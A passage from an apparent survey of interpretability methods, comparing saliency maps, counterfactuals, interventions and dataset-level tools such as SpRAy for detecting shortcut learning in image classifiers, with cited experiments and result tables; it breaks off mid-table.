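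In medical images, a network may use the type of scanner as a shortcut, and the scanner may not leave a mark in any one place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that people who inspect heatmaps one by one usually assume the shortcut is visible. It instead proposes looking across a whole dataset for correlations between attributions and a suspected attribute. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* notes that even a visible shortcut is easy to miss if its position varies from picture to picture. Models may also use features that people can't notice, according to *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025). A counterfactual that changes such a feature could appear to have changed only something else.

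A saliency map can also be too coarse to compare with a counterfactual. If the mole and the ruler mark from the earlier example share one Grad-CAM square, the heatmap neither supports nor contradicts a counterfactual that changes only the ruler mark.

A heatmap can mark a place where nothing is visible. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of a car. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a saliency map that scored single pixels. The book therefore considers Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector. But if the counterfactual for such a picture turned the car into something else, an auditor would see a mark on an empty corner and a change to the car. The auditor might then dismiss the heatmap as faulty, even though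 a counterfactual that added the white square would agree with it.

Generators can also make changes that the classifier ignores, such as the darkened background in an earlier example, and a heatmap should not highlight these. Cooke and colleagues mention that one earlier method for editing chest X-rays produced hallucinations, or invented details. Delzer and Bender want each counterfactual to change only one concept so that it is easier to interpret.

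An auditor can often test for an artefact by restoring the original pixels one region at a time. If the label stays flipped after the original background is restored, the darker background wasn't necessary for the flip. If the label reverts, the background contributed, although the pasted edges may also have affected the result. The auditor can also change only the suspected variable, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses this approach to expose shortcuts, but warns that the edited images depend on strong assumptions.

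### Hypotheses about Atari agents

The most direct test of conclusions drawn from saliency maps comes from video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied game-playing agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions from the image on the screen. They first surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour using saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the map's bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence.

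The three researchers then formed hypotheses of their own by watching saliency maps while trained agents played Breakout and Amidar. Each hypothesis stated what was salient, what the agent had supposedly learned and what behaviour resulted. They tested these hypotheses in Toybox, a version of the games in which researchers can move objects or alter the score. Toybox then draws a normal screen from the new state, whereas a blurred patch or grey square can produce a screen that would never occur in play. They compared saliency maps based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

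In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents are known for opening a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball behind it. The saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, so the first hypothesis was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should have moved the bright area with it. But the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended on the tunnel's location on the screen.

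The second hypothesis was about Amidar, in which the player moves through a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died earlier. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. Changes in reward and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27, only one of which was statistically significant.

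The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Enemies seemed brighter when they were close, but the researchers found no consistent relationship when they measured this over 1,000 frames. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away. The correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was significant.

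None of the three hypotheses was supported. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. That conclusion is reasonable, although the three results don't all show the same kind of failure. In Amidar, the maps correctly highlighted the score, since altering it harmed the agent's play, but they couldn't show how the agent used it. In the tests of tunnels and enemies, the researchers measured saliency after each change, not whether the agent aimed at the tunnel or avoided the enemy. Those results count against the maps as evidence for the hypotheses, but the agents might still have behaved as supposed. The experiments also covered only two games and one type of agent.

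### Patterns, causes and checks

The table applies these cases to a classifier with an intended feature and a suspected shortcut. A row may have more than one cause at once. A check on one picture applies only to that picture.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap marks the intended feature, and the counterfactual changes the shortcut | The network uses the shortcut and the attribution misses it; an invisible change elsewhere caused the flip | Make the same visible change by hand on many pictures, leaving the rest untouched |
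| The heatmap marks the shortcut, and the counterfactual changes the intended feature | Both features are necessary (AND); the shortcut affects the score but not the decision; the map marks conspicuous objects regardless of training | Change only the shortcut and record both score and label; compare maps from a network trained without the shortcut |
| The heatmap marks both, and no change to a single feature flips the output | Either feature is sufficient (OR); the search failed | Remove each feature alone, then both; repeat on pictures without the intended feature |
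| The heatmap marks one object, and the counterfactual changes the whole picture | The cue is spread out, such as a colour cast; the generator made unrelated changes | Restore the original colours or regions separately and see which restoration reverses the flip |
| The heatmap marks an area containing both features, and the counterfactual changes one of them | The map is too coarse; the network uses both | Edit each feature separately; use a map with a finer resolution |
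| The counterfactual adds something that was absent, and the heatmap leaves its location blank | The network responds to the added feature, but the attribution considers only removal; the generator added it by accident | Add only that feature to other pictures |

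## How methods can agree while a model uses a shortcut

When both methods point to the intended feature, their agreement needs as much checking as a mismatch, partly because training can produce it. Developers who see a shortcut in a network's heatmaps sometimes retrain the network until its heatmaps look right.

### Training a network on its heatmaps

In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each training picture that should matter. The training procedure then adds a term to the usual loss, with a weight λ:

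L = L_prediction + λ L_explanation

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested whether this changes what a network uses or only what its maps look like. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small product pictures, onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer to name the item. The planted shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole picture. It matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with 10% by chance.

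Two of the training objectives act on the gradient map ξ, scaled so that its absolute scores add up to 1. If the mask E is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere, the penalties are

Invariance = Σᵢ ξᵢ(1 − Eᵢ)

Alignment = 1 − cos(ξ, E)

The Invariance objective penalises attribution outside the item, and the Alignment objective rewards an attribution map shaped like the item. Two other objectives change the training pictures. Sufficiency adds pictures of the item on a plain background, and Uncertainty trains the network to give every class the same probability when the item is covered.

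The objectives that act on the map raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the item alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in attribution. The 14 points and the 1.6 points measure different things, so their ratio means little. The 14-point gain is close to a restatement of the training objective, because the Invariance penalty is exactly 1 minus the gradient map's share on the item. The 1.6-point gain may overstate the benefit, because Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the λ that gave the best accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts.

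A network can satisfy such a penalty without giving up a shortcut. Suppose a smile classifier computes the score m + h(w) from the smile m and the watermark's strength w, where

h(w) = 3 ReLU(w − 0.4) − 3 ReLU(w − 0.6)

and answers "smiling" if the score is at least 1. The function h is 0 for a faint watermark (w = 0.2), 0.6 for a strong one (w = 0.8), and flat around both. A face with m = 0.6 and a strong watermark scores 1.2. Its gradient is 1 for the mouth and 0 for the watermark, so the map lies entirely on the mouth and the Invariance penalty is zero. A counterfactual search that follows the gradient will lower m to just under 0.4, where the label flips. Both explanations identify the mouth, yet replacing the strong watermark with a faint one would also have flipped the label, by lowering the score to 0.6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of m = 0 and w = 0 would have revealed the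 watermark, because they give each feature 0.6.

Dembinsky and colleagues did not look for flat responses of this kind, but they found that the gains in attribution were uneven across six attribution methods. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients shifted towards the item much as the plain gradient did, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP shifted by smaller and less consistent amounts. An auditor who compared the three gradient-based maps after such training would find that they agreed on the item. That agreement would come from a single training signal, so the maps wouldn't be independent evidence for one another.

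In one case the maps seem to have changed more than the network's behaviour. When the coloured square matched the class in 95% of the training pictures, combining all four objectives made ResNet18 more accurate on random shortcuts and more reliant on the item, and made its maps much more likely to mark the item. Dembinsky and colleagues then replaced pixels in order of attribution. If a map is faithful, replacing the highest-scoring pixels first should change the label much sooner than starting with the lowest-scoring ones. Scores on this test fell across explanation methods, which suggests that the network remained sensitive to something the improved maps no longer showed. However, a lower score isn't a reliable sign of a hidden shortcut, because the scores of all six methods also fell when training on the item alone made ResNet18 more robust to strongly correlated backgrounds.

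Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar split in brain scans. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 images from 233 patients. For comparison, they trained it again with an objective that makes the Grad-CAM map shift with the image when the image is cropped or flipped. The objective doesn't use the tumour's location, so a map that consistently highlighted a shortcut would satisfy it just as well.

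| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point of the map is inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Restoring the highest-scoring pixels first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing the highest-scoring regions first (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

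With the added objective, the maps moved towards the tumours, but 82% of the map still lay outside the tumour. Of the three faithfulness tests in the last rows, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Better-placed maps are therefore weak evidence that a network relies more on the tumour. This matters particularly for these scans because earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour, such as anatomy and the choice of slice, predicts its type. Akter and colleagues don't establish that their networks used such cues, and they trained with only one random seed.

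### Training explanations to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, went further and made agreement itself a training objective. Written so that training minimises it, their loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_task − λ [μs + (1 − μ)p]

Here s is the Spearman correlation and p is the Pearson correlation between two sets of attribution scores for the same input, one from the gradient and one from integrated gradients. λ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations.

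They trained small networks on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. On the housing data with λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%, which is fairly good agreement. Increasing agreement lowered accuracy on the electricity data by less than 2 percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

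The spread to SmoothGrad and LIME is a problem for an auditor, who would normally be reassured by agreement between two methods when nobody had trained for it. Here the agreement rose because of an objective that doesn't specify which features the network should use. A network that predicted the label from the watermark alone, using a simple linear rule, could score well on both parts of the loss.

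Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether consensus training had merely made the explanations uninformative. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among the five highest-ranked features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training, compared with over 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%. The explanations had not become arbitrary, but the test can't rule out that the methods agree in ranking a shortcut highly. A network that ignores random features because they don't predict the label may still use a shortcut that does predict it in the training data.

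They also tested whether consensus training increases agreement by making networks more linear. It did make them more linear, but so did weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which hardly increased agreement. Linearity alone therefore can't explain the increase from consensus training.

Some training methods also tie attributions to counterfactuals. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* uses an attribution method to find small regions whose alteration changes the model's decision, then builds counterfactual training images from them. This method is meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts and, like training on the item alone, changes the evidence available to the network. But if an auditor later compares the same attribution method with counterfactuals made in the same way, some of their agreement may come from the shared procedure.

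Work that Dembinsky and colleagues cite shows that people can also deliberately build models whose attributions and counterfactual explanations are both misleading.

### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

Most demonstrations that explanations expose shortcuts use a shortcut the researchers already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person inspecting the explanations doesn't know what to look for. Their datasets were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

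The test added the shortcut to pictures that the network had not assigned to the shortcut's class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these pictures switched to that class. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three shortcuts and every class.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four gradient-based methods for the hand X-rays.

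| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and an ideal map marking only the shortcut, shortcut present | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, shortcut absent | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, shortcut present | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was there but largely missed the blur. On pictures without the tag, guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the two networks (0.75). The other three methods' maps were only weakly similar, so learning the shortcut did change them. An auditor could rarely use this change, because there is usually no normal network to compare with, and the map of a picture without the tag need not show anything that looks like the tag.

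False alarms were also common. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged X-rays to normal networks, the maps' similarity to the ideal map for the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation was the best method at marking a tag that the network used, but it also marked the tag most when the network ignored it.

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests why methods can agree while a model uses a shortcut. An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, produced pictures that resembled the attribution maps. The attribution methods also gave the watermark much less importance when bright pixels were stored as small numbers instead of large ones. If maps respond this strongly to conspicuous structures, they can also overstate the importance of the intended feature. A tumour with sharp edges may be bright in every map while a fainter cue determines the label, and a counterfactual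 that removes the tumour will seem to confirm the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which have the advantage that they can add the tag to an untagged X-ray. This works only if the generator can draw the tag. Similarly, a generator that gives every picture the same sharpness couldn't reveal that a model relies on blur. The saliency maps mostly miss blur too, so both methods might point to the bones of the hand while the model relies on blur.

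Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion about saliency maps. They objected that similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one of their tests with artificial maps, pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map. Instead, they trained a second classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether the network it explained relied on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and set aside 30 of each for testing, so guessing would be right half the time.

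On a dataset of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of the integrated-gradients maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture. On rendered scenes with three-dimensional shapes, it was right for nearly 100%, 100% and 99%. It did almost as well on scenes that didn't contain the shortcut and weren't from the class the shortcut had marked in training, even though people could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

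So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people don't notice. However, the second classifier had trained on heatmaps from 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it was later tested on. The shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had pointed it out in the picture. An auditor who hasn't thought of a shortcut can't train 70 networks to use it, so the result shows that the information exists but offers little help in finding it. Cardozo and colleagues call for methods that can extract it.

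### Two features in the same place

As with the lungs and side markers in the chest X-rays, a network can learn the intended feature and a shortcut together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* trained networks on watermarked faces and found that they learned to use the watermark, while the eyes still had high attribution. The paper ranks named parts of the picture by their average attribution over many pictures. This ranking can show both features because the eyes and the watermark are separate parts, but location cannot distinguish a shortcut from an intended feature that it overlaps.

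The colour cast in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case because it covers the clothing item as well as the background. Suppose the item fills 20% of the picture. A network that averages the tint over the whole picture has the same gradient at every pixel, so 20% of the attribution falls on the item. If the network averages the tint over the item alone, all of the attribution falls there. The Invariance and Alignment penalties are then both zero, even though the network still uses only the tint.

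A counterfactual that recolours only the item would match this map perfectly. Anyone looking at the counterfactual could see that the item's colour had changed and its shape had not. Converting the counterfactual into one difference score per pixel, as most agreement measures require, loses this information. Training on the item alone also helped less against the colour cast than against the square, because cutting out the item doesn't remove its tint.

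A medical treatment is often in the same place as the disease, as with a chest tube, which drains air from around a collapsed lung. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that one of the two radiologists who compared saliency maps with counterfactual videos came to believe that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by the chest tube. A coarse heatmap over that side of the chest would be consistent with the classifier using either the lung or the tube, and so would a counterfactual that expanded the lung and erased the tube at the same time.

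Counterfactuals can sometimes separate such features when heatmaps can't. In the same study, the classifier misclassified ports, small devices implanted under the skin, as lung masses. The counterfactual video showed the port shrinking, which made it clear that the classifier had not found a mass, whereas a heatmap would only have highlighted the port's location.

The usual quality scores for counterfactuals don't capture this difference. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), which deals with medical devices that co-occur with a disease, notes that standard measures do not show which region the classifier focuses on. It therefore proposes a score for how strongly the classifier relies on the spurious feature. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) computes two maps for each image, one for the shortcut's contribution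 and one for the task's. One region can in principle score highly on both, so the overlap is at least visible. A single heatmap would show only one bright area.

### Readers who accept a familiar picture

An explanation that contains a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. They saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for concepts such as floppy ears, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

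| What participants saw | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Among people who didn't know about the shortcut, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut network from 4 to 3. Only people who had been warned and also saw concept scores gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. However, someone has to choose each concept before the method can test it. A warning could also lower the rating of a sound network. People who saw only predictions rated the normal network 3 if they had been warned and 4 if they hadn't.

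*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested people with machine-learning experience on two practical tasks. In the first, participants predicted which of two networks would classify a picture correctly. One network detected buses and trains, while the other, trained on mislabelled pictures, detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants were right 67.8% of the time without saliency maps, 80.0% with SmoothGrad maps on the practice examples only, and 48.9% with maps on the test questions as well. Even artificial maps that followed simple rules and almost revealed the answer raised accuracy to just 75.6%.

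None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups were small, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points, so a substantial benefit or harm is still possible. The study also didn't test shortcuts specifically.

In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer, and they described how the network behaved. The simplest pattern was that blurring didn't change the answer when the network had found no bus or train. Of the participants without saliency maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Some participants who saw these maps proposed more elaborate theories, for example that the network had trouble with vehicles seen at certain angles. In the first task, however, artificial maps raised from 16.7% to 41.7%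 the share of participants who noticed that one network responded to cars.

A map that has nothing to do with the network can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants learned about a classifier with the help of maps that marked conspicuous parts of each picture, regardless of what the classifier used. They were worse at predicting its decisions than people who saw no explanation. This is a particular concern if real saliency maps behave as Clark and colleagues found, because they may then look informative for the same reason as these control maps.

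People also extend what they see to pictures they haven't inspected. *ExSum* (2022) notes that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they usually mean that it does so in any picture containing one, not just in those whose explanations they have seen. Similarly, people who see one heatmap and one counterfactual agree on the mouth come to believe that the network recognises smiles by the mouth in general.

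The problem remains even for experts. The two radiologists said the counterfactual videos made them more confident that the classifier was using the correct feature, but the videos did not lower their confidence in its wrong predictions overall. The videos helped more with lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones.

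## Testing reliance by intervention

Explanations can suggest which features a network relies on, and an intervention can test whether it does. An auditor changes the suspected feature, leaves the rest of the image alone and records any change in the output. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a heatmap is convincing, though its result depends on how well the auditor can change one feature without altering others.

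### Adding and removing a suspected shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues could swap the side markers of two chest X-rays by copying small patches. Removing a pacemaker is harder because the editor has to fill in the anatomy behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model for this in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

An ordinary counterfactual search accepts any realistic change that flips the classifier's output. Weng and colleagues instead look for a change that adds or removes one named shortcut. A second classifier, trained to recognise the shortcut, guides the edit, and the classifier under test has no influence on it. To keep the edit local, the program repeatedly marks the noticeably changed pixels with a mask M and restores the original picture x everywhere else:

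x′ ← M x′ + (1 − M) x

The auditor then runs the classifier under test on both versions and compares its outputs. This comparison requires no diagnoses. The method is also fast enough for large samples. Editing 1,000 faces took 46 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for DiME.

To check that the size of the change reflects reliance, the researchers trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive pictures contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table gives the average absolute change in predicted probability when they added the shortcut to balanced test pictures or removed it from them.

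| Task | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the bias, but it isn't zero for the balanced networks. An auditor who measured a change of 0.12 in a single network, and had nothing to compare it with, could easily mistake it for reliance on pacemakers.

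The direction of the change is more informative. In the most biased pacemaker network, removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. In the balanced network, both edits raised it by 0.01 to 0.02. Individual outputs still moved by 0.12, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, as they would if the edits disturbed the pictures in ways largely unrelated to pacemakers. Averaging signed changes can also hide reliance if a network treats the same feature differently in different patients.

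The generator may also change signs of the disease. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts often appeared together in its training data, it might shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker, and the output of a valid classifier would then fall. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk with the mask and, for medical images, by training the guiding classifier only on diseased patients, but they don't claim to have eliminated it. The balanced network serves as a control because it should also respond to a smaller heart, and its output didn't fall. However, it was a mediocre detector, with an AUC of 0.73.

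Few auditors have a balanced network. An easier control is to edit something irrelevant by a similar amount, as with the random patches in the marker experiment.

### Accuracy when the shortcut no longer matches the label

Subgroup accuracy uses real pictures to test whether a network relies on a shortcut, so it doesn't need a generator. In a task with two labels and one suspected shortcut, the auditor sorts the test pictures into four groups, by label and by whether the shortcut is present. The mean of the four accuracies is the average group accuracy, and the lowest is the worst-group accuracy. A network that follows only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so its average group accuracy is 50%, even if it does well on biased data.

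Delzer and Bender applied these measures to five datasets. For four of them, including the smiling faces, they selected 1,000 pictures for training and validation in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class's pictures. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appeared in half of one class's pictures and only 2% of the other's. They used the fifth dataset, the ovarian follicles, as it was. A rule based only on size would classify 82% of those follicles correctly.

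The table shows the symmetric versions and the follicles before any repair. Validation accuracy is ordinary accuracy on pictures with the same bias as the training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
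| Breast cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Growing follicle | Size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tissue classifier had the best validation accuracy, but its accuracy fell close to chance once the colour cast no longer predicted cancer. The blond-hair classifier relied less on a person's sex than the others did on colour or brightness, probably because recognising sex takes many small cues and is therefore harder to learn.

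The auditor has to use new pictures for this test. On the training pictures, the squares classifier was 100% accurate in all four groups because it had memorised the few exceptions.

A performance gap between groups doesn't identify its cause. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers usually appear with text markers, the gap can't show which of the two the network uses. One group may also be harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Editing only the pacemaker can separate these possibilities, so it complements the group comparison. But both tests require the auditor to already suspect a particular feature.

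### Finding a suspect in a large dataset

Looking at a few explanations is a poor way to find a shortcut. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, trained a network to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark on 10% of the horse pictures. Editing the watermark changed the network's answer in only 1.2% of the training pictures. Someone who checked 20 random pictures would have a 79% chance of finding no such case, and would need to check 249 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Twenty sensible-looking explanations therefore don't rule out a shortcut, even one the network uses whenever the relevant feature is present.

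Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity:

1. A program computes a heatmap hᵢ for every picture and often shrinks it.
2. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours with a similarity such as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and sets all other similarities to 0.
3. It forms the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and D their row totals. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which are close together for strongly linked heatmaps.
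4. A clustering algorithm groups these coordinates, or a person groups them by eye on a two-dimensional plot.
5. A person inspects each group and decides what strategy it represents.

In a simple test where half of the handwritten zeros were red, this produced two clear clusters, one of zeros the network recognised by colour and one of zeros it recognised by shape.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label pictures by shortcut, because most of the repair methods they compared require those labels. It worked well for the squares. For the symmetric smile dataset, it assigned the right watermark label to about 96% of the pictures but was much less accurate on the rare groups. Ten unsmiling faces had a strong watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in that group, and only six of them belonged there. They got no usable labels for the asymmetric smile dataset or for either version of the hair dataset.

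Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they tried many settings and then drew most groups by hand. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. But the clusters that spoiled the labelling pointed to the unplanned black bar and background colours, which may be what an auditor wants to find. SpRAy seems more useful for suggesting possible shortcuts than for counting how many pictures each one affects.

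Heatmaps also tend to cluster by position. When Hinns and Martens placed digits in different corners of a picture, SpRAy grouped them by corner instead of by digit. If a watermark appeared in different places across images, SpRAy would split its heatmaps into several smaller clusters.

Segment attribution tables avoid this by naming the parts of each picture. A segmentation model outlines parts such as eyes, mane and watermark, and the table gives each part i its average saliency,

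āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) Σ MᵢA

where A is the heatmap, Mᵢ is 1 inside the part and 0 outside, and Zᵢ is its number of pixels. The absolute values of these averages rank the parts within each picture, and the ranks are then averaged over many pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* tested this by watermarking different shares of the zebras in a training set. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras had one. Adding watermarks to the test pictures made little difference to accuracy until the share passed 25%.

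This is an advantage over accuracy alone, but it depends largely on comparing networks. Clark and colleagues found that saliency methods can favour a watermark whatever the network has learned, so a high rank in one network's table would be weaker evidence of reliance than a rank that rises with the bias.

Counterfactual frequency tables count changed answers instead of saliency. For each label l, such as "grass", the basic table gives

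CoF(l) = number of parts labelled l whose editing changes the predicted class

In the horse and zebra pictures, trees (5.3% of pictures) and grass (4.6%) ranked highest and the watermark (1.2%) ranked seventh, because trees and grass are more common. When Hinns and Martens divided these figures by how often each part occurred, the watermark ranked first, with a changed answer in 24.5% of cases, ahead of banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%). This ranking is still uncertain, because they replaced watermarks with generated content but blurred most other parts.

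The type of edit can matter a great deal. In another test, replacing water with grass in photographs of rowing boats changed the answer for about 70% of the water segments. But the generator sometimes altered the rowers' faces or added text, so removing the water may not explain all of those changes. The edits also targeted only one part at a time, so the tables would miss a shortcut whenever another feature was enough to preserve the answer.

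Both kinds of table can include only parts that the segmentation model recognises. A common general-purpose model has 133 categories, which don't include "watermark".

### Using a teacher's verdict on each counterfactual

Counterfactual knowledge distillation doesn't require a list of possible shortcuts in advance, and the teacher doesn't have to identify the shortcut. For each picture, a program generates counterfactuals that change the network's answer, and a teacher who knows the task decides whether the real class has changed as well. If the network now labels an unsmiling face "smiling" only because its watermark is stronger, the teacher rejects the new label. The altered picture then adds to one of the rare groups in the training data, labelled "not smiling", and the network is trained again.

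The feedback accuracy summarises the verdicts on counterfactuals made from validation pictures:

Feedback accuracy = counterfactuals whose new label the teacher accepts / all counterfactuals generated

If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 counterfactuals, the other 70 changed the network's answer without changing the real class, which is strong evidence of a problem. A high feedback accuracy is harder to interpret, because the teacher also accepts a counterfactual that changes both the smile and the watermark. A network could therefore have a feedback accuracy of 1 and still use the watermark. The measure depends on the teacher's competence and on whether the generator can change the shortcut.

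Bender and colleagues tested whether the teacher's verdicts matter or whether extra pictures are enough. On the squares dataset, the classifier improved when the teacher was a human, a network trained on unbiased data, or a program that knew the location of the relevant square. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

The choice of counterfactual method also mattered. For the tissue images, average group accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer but fell to 48.4% with DiME. In the published follicle examples, the counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before successful training, but afterward they changed the inner cells first.

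Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. All four received the correct group labels. The table gives average group accuracy on test pictures, in percent.

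| Method | Squares, symmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Blond hair, symmetric | Tissue, symmetric | Tissue, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Reweighting | 52.1 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
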